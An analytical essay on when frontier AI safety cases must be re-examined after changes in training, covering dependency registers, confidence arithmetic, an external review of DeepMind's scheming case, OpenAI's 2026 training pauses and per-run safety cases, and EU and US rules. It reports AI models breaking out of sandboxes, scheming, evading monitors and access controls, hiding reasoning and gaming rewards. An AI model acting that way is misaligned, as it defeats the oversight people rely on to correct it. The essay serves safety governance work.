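*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) sets out in more detail what should happen when something changes. The developer keeps a register that records, for each piece of evidence, the exact configuration tested, a review date and the components the evidence depends on. The developer rates each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral, and each later change as a patch, minor or major. If the model is critical to a piece of evidence, a patch requires a person to review the evidence, a minor change requires a retest, and a major change makes the evidence invalid. For a relevant dependency, a minor change requires a review and a major change requires a retest. For a peripheral one, only a major change requires a review.

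A claim that loses its evidence goes back to "unresolved". Until a deadline, the company can use evidence that is waiting for a retest to support a system's existing use, but not to justify giving the system more authority. For example, a company that had just retrained its model could not cite the old two-hour tests to justify letting the model run for two days.

The register has no separate component for the training method, so new rewards would count as a change to the model, and someone would have to decide whether that change was minor or major. That decision is much like deciding whether a change is "material", except that everyone knows beforehand what each answer will lead to. The scheme also doesn't add up patches, so Srivastava advises companies to set their own limit on accumulated changes. The only demonstration so far uses an invented customer-refund agent.

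### Four assumptions and three changes

Suppose a company wants to let a model work unattended on its customers' software. Its top claim is that this poses no unacceptable risk of serious cyber harm. The company supports that claim with three sub-claims, all of which it considers necessary.

One sub-claim, about ability, is that the model could not carry out a serious attack during a job. The evidence is a set of two-hour hacking tests that the model failed. This assumes that the test tasks are as long as real ones and that the tests draw out the model's full ability. Another sub-claim, about monitoring, is that a second model reading the first one's reasoning would notice an attempt. This assumes that the first model reasons in readable text. The remaining sub-claim, about conduct, is that the model stops and asks when an access control blocks it. The evidence is a set of two-hour behaviour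 tests and the good record of the model's predecessor. The company assumes that the test tasks are as long as real ones and that the new model's rewards are like its predecessor's.

The table shows how three possible changes would affect this case. It labels the sub-claims "reuse", "recheck" or "revise". These labels come from a method by Kokaly and colleagues, described in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025).

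| | Longer RL tasks | Architecture that reasons without text | Faster implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption: test tasks as long as real ones | Broken | Holds | Holds |
| Assumption: reasoning in readable text | In doubt | Broken | Holds |
| Assumption: rewards like the predecessor's | Broken | Holds | Holds |
| Assumption: tests draw out full ability | In doubt | In doubt | Holds |
| Sub-claim on ability | Revise | Recheck | Reuse |
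| Sub-claim on monitoring | Recheck | Revise | Reuse |
| Sub-claim on conduct | Revise | Reuse | Reuse |

In the first column, the company trains the model on tasks that keep it working for two days and then sells it for jobs of that length. This breaks two assumptions, because real tasks are now much longer than the test tasks, and the rewards now favour finishing long jobs, which the predecessor's rewards did not. The sub-claims on ability and conduct are therefore no longer supported, and neither is the top claim that depends on them. The other two assumptions are in doubt. The testing software may stop the model too early for it to show what it can do, and the new training may have changed how it writes out its reasoning. Staff can start re-assessing the monitoring claim by reading samples of that reasoning from long jobs.

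The company then knows which evidence to replace. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that the model bypasses access controls in fewer than 1% of jobs. By Srivastava's calculation, it needs 299 independent trials without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. At two days each, the trials would take 598 days of running time, although the company can run many at once.

In the second column, the tasks and rewards stay the same, but a new architecture reasons in internal numbers instead of text. The monitor has nothing to read, so the monitoring claim no longer holds, even though the model hasn't misbehaved or been tested yet. The ability claim needs a recheck because testers often draw out a model's full ability by letting it reason in writing, and the new model may need other techniques. The conduct claim still stands according to the register. A careful reviewer might object, because the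 predecessor earned its good record with a different architecture, and the company listed similar rewards as an assumption but forgot to list similar architecture.

In the third column, engineers rewrite the software to run the same calculations twice as fast. All four assumptions hold, so the company can reuse all three sub-claims, whereas a fixed schedule might require it to repeat every test. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction for machines such as robots, where an update that leaves a component's interface unchanged may need only local checks, while one that changes the boundaries between components may invalidate several claims. Here, the local check is whether the old and new software give the same outputs, apart from small rounding differences. The case would need more work if it relied on a person watching the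 model live, because that person would now have half as long to react.

### How much confidence is left

The company may be unsure whether an assumption holds. Suppose it is 95% confident in each of its four assumptions, and the case needs all of them. If the assumptions are independent, meaning that whether one holds doesn't change the probability that the others do, the probability that all four hold is 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

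Suppose the company makes a milder change than those in the table, lengthening its RL tasks from two hours to three while customers' jobs stay the same. It is now unclear whether the rewards are still similar enough to the predecessor's and whether the tests still draw out the model's full ability, so confidence in each of these two assumptions falls to 0.7. The probability that all four assumptions hold is then 0.95² × 0.7² ≈ 0.44. At least one is more likely than not to be false, even though the model has not failed a test. This does not mean there is a 56% chance that the model is dangerous, because a model can be safe even when an assumption in its safety case is false.

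The calculation depends heavily on independence, which is doubtful here because a single change in rewards weakened two of the assumptions. If those two are either both true or both false, the probability that both hold is 0.7 instead of 0.49, and the total rises to 0.95² × 0.7 ≈ 0.63. If the company knows nothing about how the four assumptions are related, it can say only that the total lies between 0.30 and 0.70. The lower bound is 1 minus the sum of the doubts (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.7), and the upper bound is the confidence in the weakest assumption.

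Shared causes are more dangerous when one safeguard is supposed to back up another. Srivastava gives the example of two controls that fail 10% and 20% of the time. If they are independent, they fail together 2% of the time. If the same weakness affects both, they could fail together up to 10% of the time, five times as often. A company that assumes independence may also overlook that when one assumption fails, others can become less certain. If the new rewards turn out to have changed the model's conduct, for example, staff should be less confident that its reasoning has stayed the same.

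Barrett and colleagues applied both methods, multiplying confidences and adding doubts, to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The developer promises to take a model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack: one day to detect it, five to update the safety case and one to switch the model off. The argument has seven components, and to be 95% confident in the promise, the developer would have to be about 99.3% confident in each. Barrett and colleagues doubted that anyone could be that confident in claims about future events. They also pointed out that the three stages might share staff and a budget, so the components are not really independent.

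Multiplying also penalises thoroughness. If the company in the example listed ten assumptions at 0.95 each instead of four, its total would fall from 0.81 to 0.60, even though the model was the same and the company had been more open about its assumptions. A developer that had to reach a minimum figure would have a reason to list fewer assumptions. The arithmetic is more useful for comparing one case before and after a change than for deciding whether a model is safe. Barrett and colleagues found credible numbers very hard to produce, but thought trying to produce them improved the case.

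### An outside review of a real case

In 2025 Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and enough awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

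For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), six people examined the published case for about a day a week over three months. They praised its clear structure but found that it did not define conditions for re-evaluation. Google DeepMind expected the case to cover "immediate successors" for four months but did not tie that limit to anything measurable. The case also did not explain what would happen when the company updated the model, or whether "the model" included its tools, memory and scaffolding.

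A successor trained with very different rewards could therefore count as covered if it arrived soon enough. Four months is a long time, because a company can finish training three models in that period, as Anthropic did in 2026.

The reviewers were also concerned that the case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, many of which the company was working to add because a model that understands its situation and plans creatively is a better assistant. They wanted the case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it. They recommended that it list triggers for re-evaluation, including model updates and jumps in capability, and apply only to stated versions, settings and capability levels.

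The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and could not tell whether the case had informed a release decision or was written as research. The company may have had internal triggers for re-assessment that it did not publish. The reviewers' findings show what was missing from the public argument, which an outsider could not have used to tell when a new model needed a new case.

Companies that build on someone else's model face an added difficulty because the supplier can change it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives the example of RobotCorp, which uses Gemini 2.5 to write and submit changes to its software. RobotCorp's case covers the model as the company has configured it, and lists Google's underlying agent as something it relies on but does not assure. If Google changed its training method, one of RobotCorp's assumptions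 could fail even though RobotCorp had changed nothing. Lee and colleagues note that suppliers may update models without notice, so writing down the assumption helps only if the supplier tells its customers when it changes the model.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

A register catches only those changes that affect something on the list. The company in the worked example overlooked its predecessor's architecture, and experts can overlook more basic assumptions. Google DeepMind assumed that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, someone with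 access to an important system made a bad change without hiding it, and the ordinary controls did not stop it.

The reviewers did find this assumption, which suggests that outsiders can add to a developer's list. Barrett and colleagues also offer developers a checklist of places to look, including interactions with other systems, unexpected uses and conflicts between the assumptions of different safety cases. For problems that nobody can foresee, they recommend monitoring the system in use. They admit that this doesn't remove the difficulty, because a developer can't estimate how often monitoring will miss problems no one has imagined. A developer could respond by putting more effort into limiting and recovering from damage, whatever its cause.

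Srivastava's default rule covers missing entries. If a piece of evidence has no listed dependencies, the developer must retest it after any change larger than a patch, so leaving the entry blank creates work. The rule does not help when the developer lists three dependencies and misses a fourth. This is a good reason to schedule regular reviews as well, since they take place whether or not anyone foresaw the change.

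### Cases written to justify a decision

A company that has already decided to release a model can write a safety case to justify that decision. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for harming people's reasoning and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. Someone who has to argue that a system is safe may choose tests it is likely to pass and stop looking for problems once the argument seems complete.

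Barrett and colleagues accept that developers will be biased and compare them to defence lawyers, who are supposed to argue for one side. The process therefore also needs a prosecutor. They recommend that the team first attack its own case, then hand it to colleagues who did not work on it, and finally to outsiders, revising it after each round. As an example of what outsiders can contribute, they cite a review of a missile defence system in which reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. A participant said the reviewers found it partly because they were not inclined to confirm that the system was safe.

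The comparison with a court is too generous to current practice, because a prosecutor can usually see the evidence. The people who reviewed Google DeepMind's case had to guess at the company's oversight arrangements and write their own account of how harm might occur. They wrote three "counter-cases" against the case's main steps. Some AI researchers have similarly proposed that decision-makers read a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence has considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases.

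Writing assumptions down early gives some protection, because the developer has to say what would invalidate the safety case before it knows which change it will want to make. An inconvenient assumption is also harder to drop once others have read it. This works only if the assumption is precise. A company in a hurry could describe almost any rewards as "like the predecessor's", but it would have less room for argument if it had written that at least 90% of the training tasks would take an expert less than four hours.

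### Falling short of established practice

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work in safety engineering, think that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without enough of the practice behind it. In other industries, engineers start the case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly begin with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests did not reveal a problem. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that test flights are only one part of the argument. They also criticize a published template that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

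They also criticise AI researchers' reason for recommending safety cases, which is that other industries have used them successfully. If AI companies leave out the methods those industries rely on, that success is no reason to expect the same result. At worst, companies would get what safety engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already wanted to believe.

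Starting a safety case late is a particular problem when the training method changes. A case begun at the design stage would record why the developer chose certain rewards and a certain architecture, and which dangers it considered at the time. A later change to the rewards or architecture would then contradict an entry in the case. A case assembled from tests on a finished model may have no such entry. Feakins and colleagues give the example of managers weighing an architecture that performs better but obscures the model's reasoning. They want that discussion to happen before anyone builds it.

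Their criticism applies more to some proposals than to others. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues recommend starting the safety case during development and updating it after release, but consider the treatment brief. Some established methods may also transfer badly to AI. Lee and colleagues explain that a traditional safety case concerns a system that engineers have built to a specification, from parts whose behaviour they understand. AI developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it, so any list of dangers from the design stage will have more gaps than a similar list for an engine. Such a list is still useful, but the gaps give developers a reason to keep adding to it.

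The record of safety cases in other industries is also less solid than the argument for borrowing them implies. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether they work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Researchers who work on AI safety cases disagree about how much safety cases will help, according to *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, which draws on correspondence with several of them. OpenAI has begun to apply safety cases to RL runs, so it makes part of the safety argument while it can still change the training.

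## Re-examine at every stage of training, whatever has changed

A developer can review every large training run, and review the model again each time more people are about to use it, without waiting for test scores to change or a written assumption to prove false. Nobody then has to decide whether new rewards are a "material" change, because the review happens either way.

Under this approach, the two-day model would have faced at least three reviews: before the RL on long tasks, before staff used it for real work, and before customers did. At the first, reviewers would have examined the proposed tasks and rewards while the rewards were still easy to change. They could have asked whether those rewards favoured getting round an access control.

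The company still has to decide which training runs are large enough to review. This is easier than judging whether a change affects safety, since the company knows roughly how big a run will be before it starts. But a size cut-off is effectively a compute trigger, and many small runs could fall below it and go unreviewed.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI moved toward this approach in the second half of 2026. In July its models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident showed that OpenAI could not rely only on a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) to contain a very capable model.

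According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company then stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It reviewed the affected work item by item to decide what could safely resume. It also paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while staff attacked its research environments to find weak points and extended the monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer because it first wanted to train at a smaller scale, to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

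Small runs are informative about a large one only if behaviour changes fairly smoothly with scale. Anthropic's forecasts relied on much the same assumption.

OpenAI also began to require stronger evidence throughout training that a model's behaviour is aligned, meaning that the model acts as its developers intend and responds to human oversight. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had required safeguards during development only for a model that reached the Critical level, but the new requirement applies before a model reaches that level.

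Capability still determined how strict some of the controls were. The other reason OpenAI gave for the changes was its 7 August conclusion about Astra's cyber capability, although Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident. The company now monitors all RL training and testing that involves tools for models at least as capable as Sol, another of its models. For Astra, it also monitors any other tool use.

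### A safety case before each reinforcement learning run

OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It doubted that anyone could yet make a safety case as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. 卜 wrote on a Chinese financial news site, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, that the requirement also applies to starting a run and that OpenAI was already putting the guidelines into practice.

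The documentation covers alignment, containment and monitoring. For alignment, the developer uses AI agents and human reviewers to check the training data and repair tasks on which a model could score well by cheating. It also adjusts the graders, the software that assigns rewards, to penalise cheating. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a rate that would block further progress. The graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave out reasoning that would reveal misbehaviour.

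For containment, the developer uses saved versions of the models it is training to attack its own sandboxes, and keeps tamper-proof records of what agents did. For monitoring, it needs a live system that catches most misbehaviour of known kinds. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

None of this directly shows what has changed since the last run. The closest item is "prior run analysis", which thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists among the checks on training tasks and grading. The detailed summaries by 卜 and The Indian Express do not mention a separate requirement to list the differences. That is consistent with reviewing everything regardless of change, but it makes the reviewers' job harder. Someone reading a long safety case for the sixth time could easily miss the one paragraph about rewards that differs from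 the fifth version. A short list of differences at the front would take the training team little effort and show reviewers where the old evidence is weakest.

OpenAI included one trigger that works like a defeater in a safety case. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a security flaw, the company must immediately start a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

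Before a run goes ahead, someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent that includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice president of the research division, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. This is stricter than the Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

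Extra vetoes add more when the leaders judge independently. Suppose three leaders each have a 60% chance of spotting a fatal flaw. If their judgements are independent, the probability that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94. If all three rely on the same summary from the training team, they may all miss the same flaw, and the probability could be close to 0.6. A written dissent helps because it gives the leaders a source of information that the training team did not write. Vetoes also stop sound runs. If each leader wrongly blocks 5% of those, three independent leaders will block about 14% (1 − 0.95³).

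*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, highlights two more items. The senior people in charge of a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's output, such as for training data or for grading another model. These uses can spread a fault to a model whose own training method looks unchanged, so a reviewer who checked only that model's rewards would miss it.

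The guidelines cover only RL, not the use of models inside or outside the company. They also apply late to a change of architecture, since a developer chooses the architecture before pre-training. A design that did more of its reasoning in internal numbers would not need such a safety case until RL began, after the company had paid for the first large run. thezvi would also like an attempt at serious misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. He thinks the full list would greatly improve on current practice but still fall short of a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

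### Reviews between research, internal use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) fills part of the gap. It divides a model's life into three stages: research, in which staff train and test it in sandboxes; internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

The company relies on different safeguards at each stage. During training, it does not yet know how well aligned a model is, so it depends heavily on sandboxing and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models keep trying to reach the internet, escape, or contact agents they should be isolated from. Once people use a model for real work, the model needs wider access, and safety depends more on its alignment and on the product's controls.

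A move to a new setting is a good reason to repeat a review, even when nobody has retrained the model. During training, the safety argument may rest mostly on evidence that the sandbox holds, but that evidence is worth very little once the model is working on a customer's computer. A rule that required a review only when the model changed would not require one here.

OpenAI also checks monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. Monitorability can change from one generation of models to the next. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's oversight bodies, mentions that Korbak had investigated why monitorability had dropped in Astra-class models.

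The reviews can end in a refusal. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Outsiders have a harder time telling what a model must do to pass. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, with oversight from a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In August it promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training and deployment together, and in September it was working on a framework to codify its safety cases. The latest version of the Preparedness Framework still appears to be Version 2, which OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The stage reviews are therefore set out mainly in blog posts, which a company can abandon more quietly than a formal policy.

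### Assessing the training as well as the model

Outside assessors have mostly tested finished or nearly finished models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add to the evidence about their capabilities and safeguards. In at least one early exception, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's evidence about the consequences of a mistake in training, and the reviewer mostly agreed with the company's analysis.

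On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations whose staff will work with its internal material. According to thezvi, who quotes the announcements at length, the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, and are meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert action against what the developers intend:

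1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Testing the finished model cannot settle the claim about incentives, because a model might behave well in every test even though its training sometimes rewarded it for deceiving a monitor. The assessors have to look at the tasks, the graders and the attempts that earned high rewards. OpenAI will therefore give Apollo relevant training data, saved versions of models, records of interventions during training and examples of behaviour that monitors flagged.

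Assessors can do part of this work by sampling. Suppose a run includes 10 million attempts, and the assessors read 3,000 at random without finding one in which the model earned a reward by evading a control. They can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all attempts were of that kind (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But 0.1% of 10 million is 10,000, which might be enough to teach the model to evade controls. The calculation also holds only if the assessors would recognise every case. They therefore also need to search for suspicious attempts and consider what behaviour the rewards favour. A grader that checks only whether a task is finished gives the model some incentive to get round obstacles, even if the model did not do so in any sampled attempt.

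The claim about detectable reasoning supports the two claims about behaviour, because a record of good behaviour is weak evidence if the model could have hidden what it was doing. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that current models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results. As good behaviour in tests becomes less trustworthy, developers have more need to know what the training rewarded.

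This also means that assessors examine the training method itself. A finding that one run did not reward subversion is not evidence about a later run with different tasks and graders. To establish Apollo's first claim for every run, a developer would have to examine the new rewards each time.

METR will study OpenAI's largest RL run to date, which may be the one the company held back in August. It will sample saved versions of the model, the model's attempts during training, and monitoring records to look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of the alignment tests OpenAI uses after post-training, with a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, and its findings are mainly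 for OpenAI's researchers.

### Who does the reviewing

Most people who conduct these reviews work for the company whose models they are judging. The leaders who can veto a run also have reasons to want it to go ahead, and the head of research may have proposed it. Staff will put a dissent in writing only if they feel free to do so.

That freedom is now in dispute at OpenAI, which dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in the autumn of 2026. Wang had co-led its safety cases programme. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and unsure where they stand. They describe conduct that had been normal a month earlier and deny leaking information to the press. thezvi reports that the stated grounds were improperly sharing information while working with outside safety researchers. Whoever is right, employees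 who watched the dismissals may write milder dissents.

Separately, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff who assess catastrophic risks, in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

The outside assessors are only a partial remedy. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. thezvi welcomes the November agreements but argues that they fall well short of the pledge. The engagements are brief, and the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and are limited in whom they may talk to. METR's study of the RL run is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment it had proposed. None of the four organisations is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, so an outsider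 still could not confirm that a required review took place or that a veto stopped a run.

The rules on publication are better than giving OpenAI a simple right of approval. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's two reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. By comparison, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text.

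### Routine reviews and tests that no longer fit

If most runs are sound, most reviews will find nothing serious, and staff may come to treat them as paperwork. Reviews on a fixed calendar have the same weakness, but reviewing at every stage also requires a fast-moving company to hold more reviews with less time for each. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with new models and has since left the company, thinks its pace already harms this work. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes his view that OpenAI moves from launch to launch without the care he believes is needed. He would prefer the slow planning and layers of redundancy found in nuclear power stations and busy airports.

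Even a careful review may use the wrong tests. OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways that the usual tests had missed, so the company had to build new evaluations from those failures, and it added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Dividing the process into stages did help, because the failures appeared during limited internal use rather than after a public release. But staff found them by using the model, not through a review.

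Even well-chosen tests can also stop working. METR found that its measurement of how long GPT-5.6 Sol could work depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. A reviewer could have an up-to-date result from the right test on the right model and still not know how to interpret it.

A record of changes and assumptions would help reviewers notice when a test no longer fits. Transluce's assessment of whether OpenAI's tests cover the right behaviour could help too.

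### What it costs, and who else pays

OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the inference it monitors (running a model, as opposed to adjusting it), though the figure varies widely between kinds of work. RL involves a lot of inference because the model has to attempt each task before a grader can score it. If, say, 70% of a run's computation went on these attempts, monitoring all of them would add about 14% to the total computation (0.7 × 0.2). This doesn't include the time staff spend writing, challenging and reading the safety cases.

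Delay may be a bigger problem. OpenAI says the new security standards have caused great cost and delays to its frontier research, and in mid-August a significant amount of work involving Astra was still paused. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, OpenAI says that suspending the training and testing of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

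OpenAI proposes common standards so that the more cautious companies do not fall behind, but it would tie them to capability thresholds. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time their models were about to pass a threshold. For the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people could still monitor the models.

The proposed metric is mainly perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. On its own, perplexity could easily fail to reflect the RL that produced the two-day model, so these standards would depend heavily on the other evaluations.

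## What laws and codes require after a material change

OpenAI chose to review its models at every stage of training and could stop, but a legal requirement is harder to drop. Legislators have to decide which models a law covers and when a developer must renew an existing assessment. They usually base coverage on the amount of computation used in training, and renewal on whether the model has changed materially.

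A new training method can fail to trigger either test. Nobody has to assess whether the change was material if the model is below the compute threshold. Above the threshold, the answer depends on what "material" means and who decides.

### Which models the rules cover

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications). A developer can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can add a model below this threshold to the category on other grounds, such as its benchmark results, autonomy or number of users.

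California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Under the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the act does not treat companies that only host, license or build on someone else's model as frontier developers. A company that gave a licensed model a browser, a memory and two days to work would therefore have no duties under the act, even if the model became much more autonomous. The governor signed the amended act in March 2026, but according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it does not take effect until 1 January 2027,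 so no company has duties under it yet.

All three laws count raw operations, whereas Anthropic's old fourfold rule adjusted for better algorithms. Raw operations are easy to estimate before training starts. A common rule of thumb is six times the number of parameters (the model's learned numbers) times the number of tokens (word fragments) it will train on. For 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

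### Lighter checks and full assessments under the EU code

The AI Act leaves most of the detail to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Companies can sign the code or show another way that they comply with the act. The Commission's powers to request information, demand access to a model or order a recall began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

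Signatories run light evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. They choose when to trigger these evaluations and justify the choice in their safety framework. The code's suggested triggers are based on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computation a model uses while working) or affordances (what a model's setting allows it to do, such as use tools). The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes the aim as an "always on" safety culture.

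A developer could use this list to schedule a check after every RL run, since that is a stage of development, and another whenever it lets the model run for longer. If it chose only dates and amounts of training compute as trigger points, it might miss both changes. The Commission could object that those trigger points were not appropriate, but only if it noticed the problem.

The developer must complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market. It records the results in a Model Report for the Commission's AI Office and explains why the remaining risks are acceptable. If the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined this explanation, it must do another full assessment and update the report.

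The code's examples of such grounds include a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances, for instance through further post-training, access to more tools or more inference compute. This example is the closest to a change in training method. Others are a material change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss, and evidence that the original tests do not reflect real conditions. An incident at another company can count if the models are similar.

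Signatories must also list in the Model Report the foreseeable conditions under which their explanation would no longer hold, and the occurrence of any of these is another ground for an update. This is very close to writing down the assumptions of a safety case. For example, a developer could write "customers' jobs are no longer than our longest test" and would then have a precise trigger for an update when that stopped being true, although the code does not require this much precision.

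A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the assessment and the update before putting the changed version on the market. In other cases, it must finish them within a reasonable time. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this report if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one.

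In the Model Report, the developer describes the model's architecture, training method and data, and how these differ from those of its other models on the market. This gives regulators the short list of differences that OpenAI's RL guidelines seem to lack. But the code does not make a difference on that list a reason to re-test, and its examples of grounds for an update do not include architecture.

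### When a model counts as similarly safe

A developer can compare its model with a "safe reference model", one that has already been through a full assessment or was on the market before the code came out. The developer must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model counts as similarly safe or safer, for one particular risk, if it meets three conditions:

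1. The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause that kind of harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
3. The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk.

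Passing the test lets the developer skip the six-monthly update and the outside evaluation that the code otherwise requires for that risk.

The third condition is the code's best protection against a change of method. A model could match its predecessor on every benchmark and still fail it because its architecture hides more of its reasoning. The condition is weak, however, in depending on what the developer "knows", because a developer that has never measured how often its model evades monitors doesn't know of any difference in that tendency. The code calls for signatories to leave a safety margin for uncertainty, which helps, but the developer still decides how wide to make it.

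### When someone else retrains the model

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that fine-tunes a model built by another developer becomes a provider, with a provider's legal duties, if the fine-tuning uses more than one third of the compute that went into training the original model. If the original model poses systemic risk and the company neither knows nor can estimate the compute used to train it, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

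The Commission expected that few modifications would at first reach the threshold of a third of the model's original training compute. The rule spares thousands of small companies from writing a Model Report when they fine-tune a model on their own documents. But it is a poor guide to whether old evidence still holds, because a company can change what a model is rewarded for with far less compute.

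For the original developer, the guidelines treat all development after the first large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. New RL therefore never counts as creating a new model, however much it changes behaviour, and the duty to re-assess depends entirely on the rule for updating Model Reports. Google's framework has a similar effect because it groups versions by their foundational training run.

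### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

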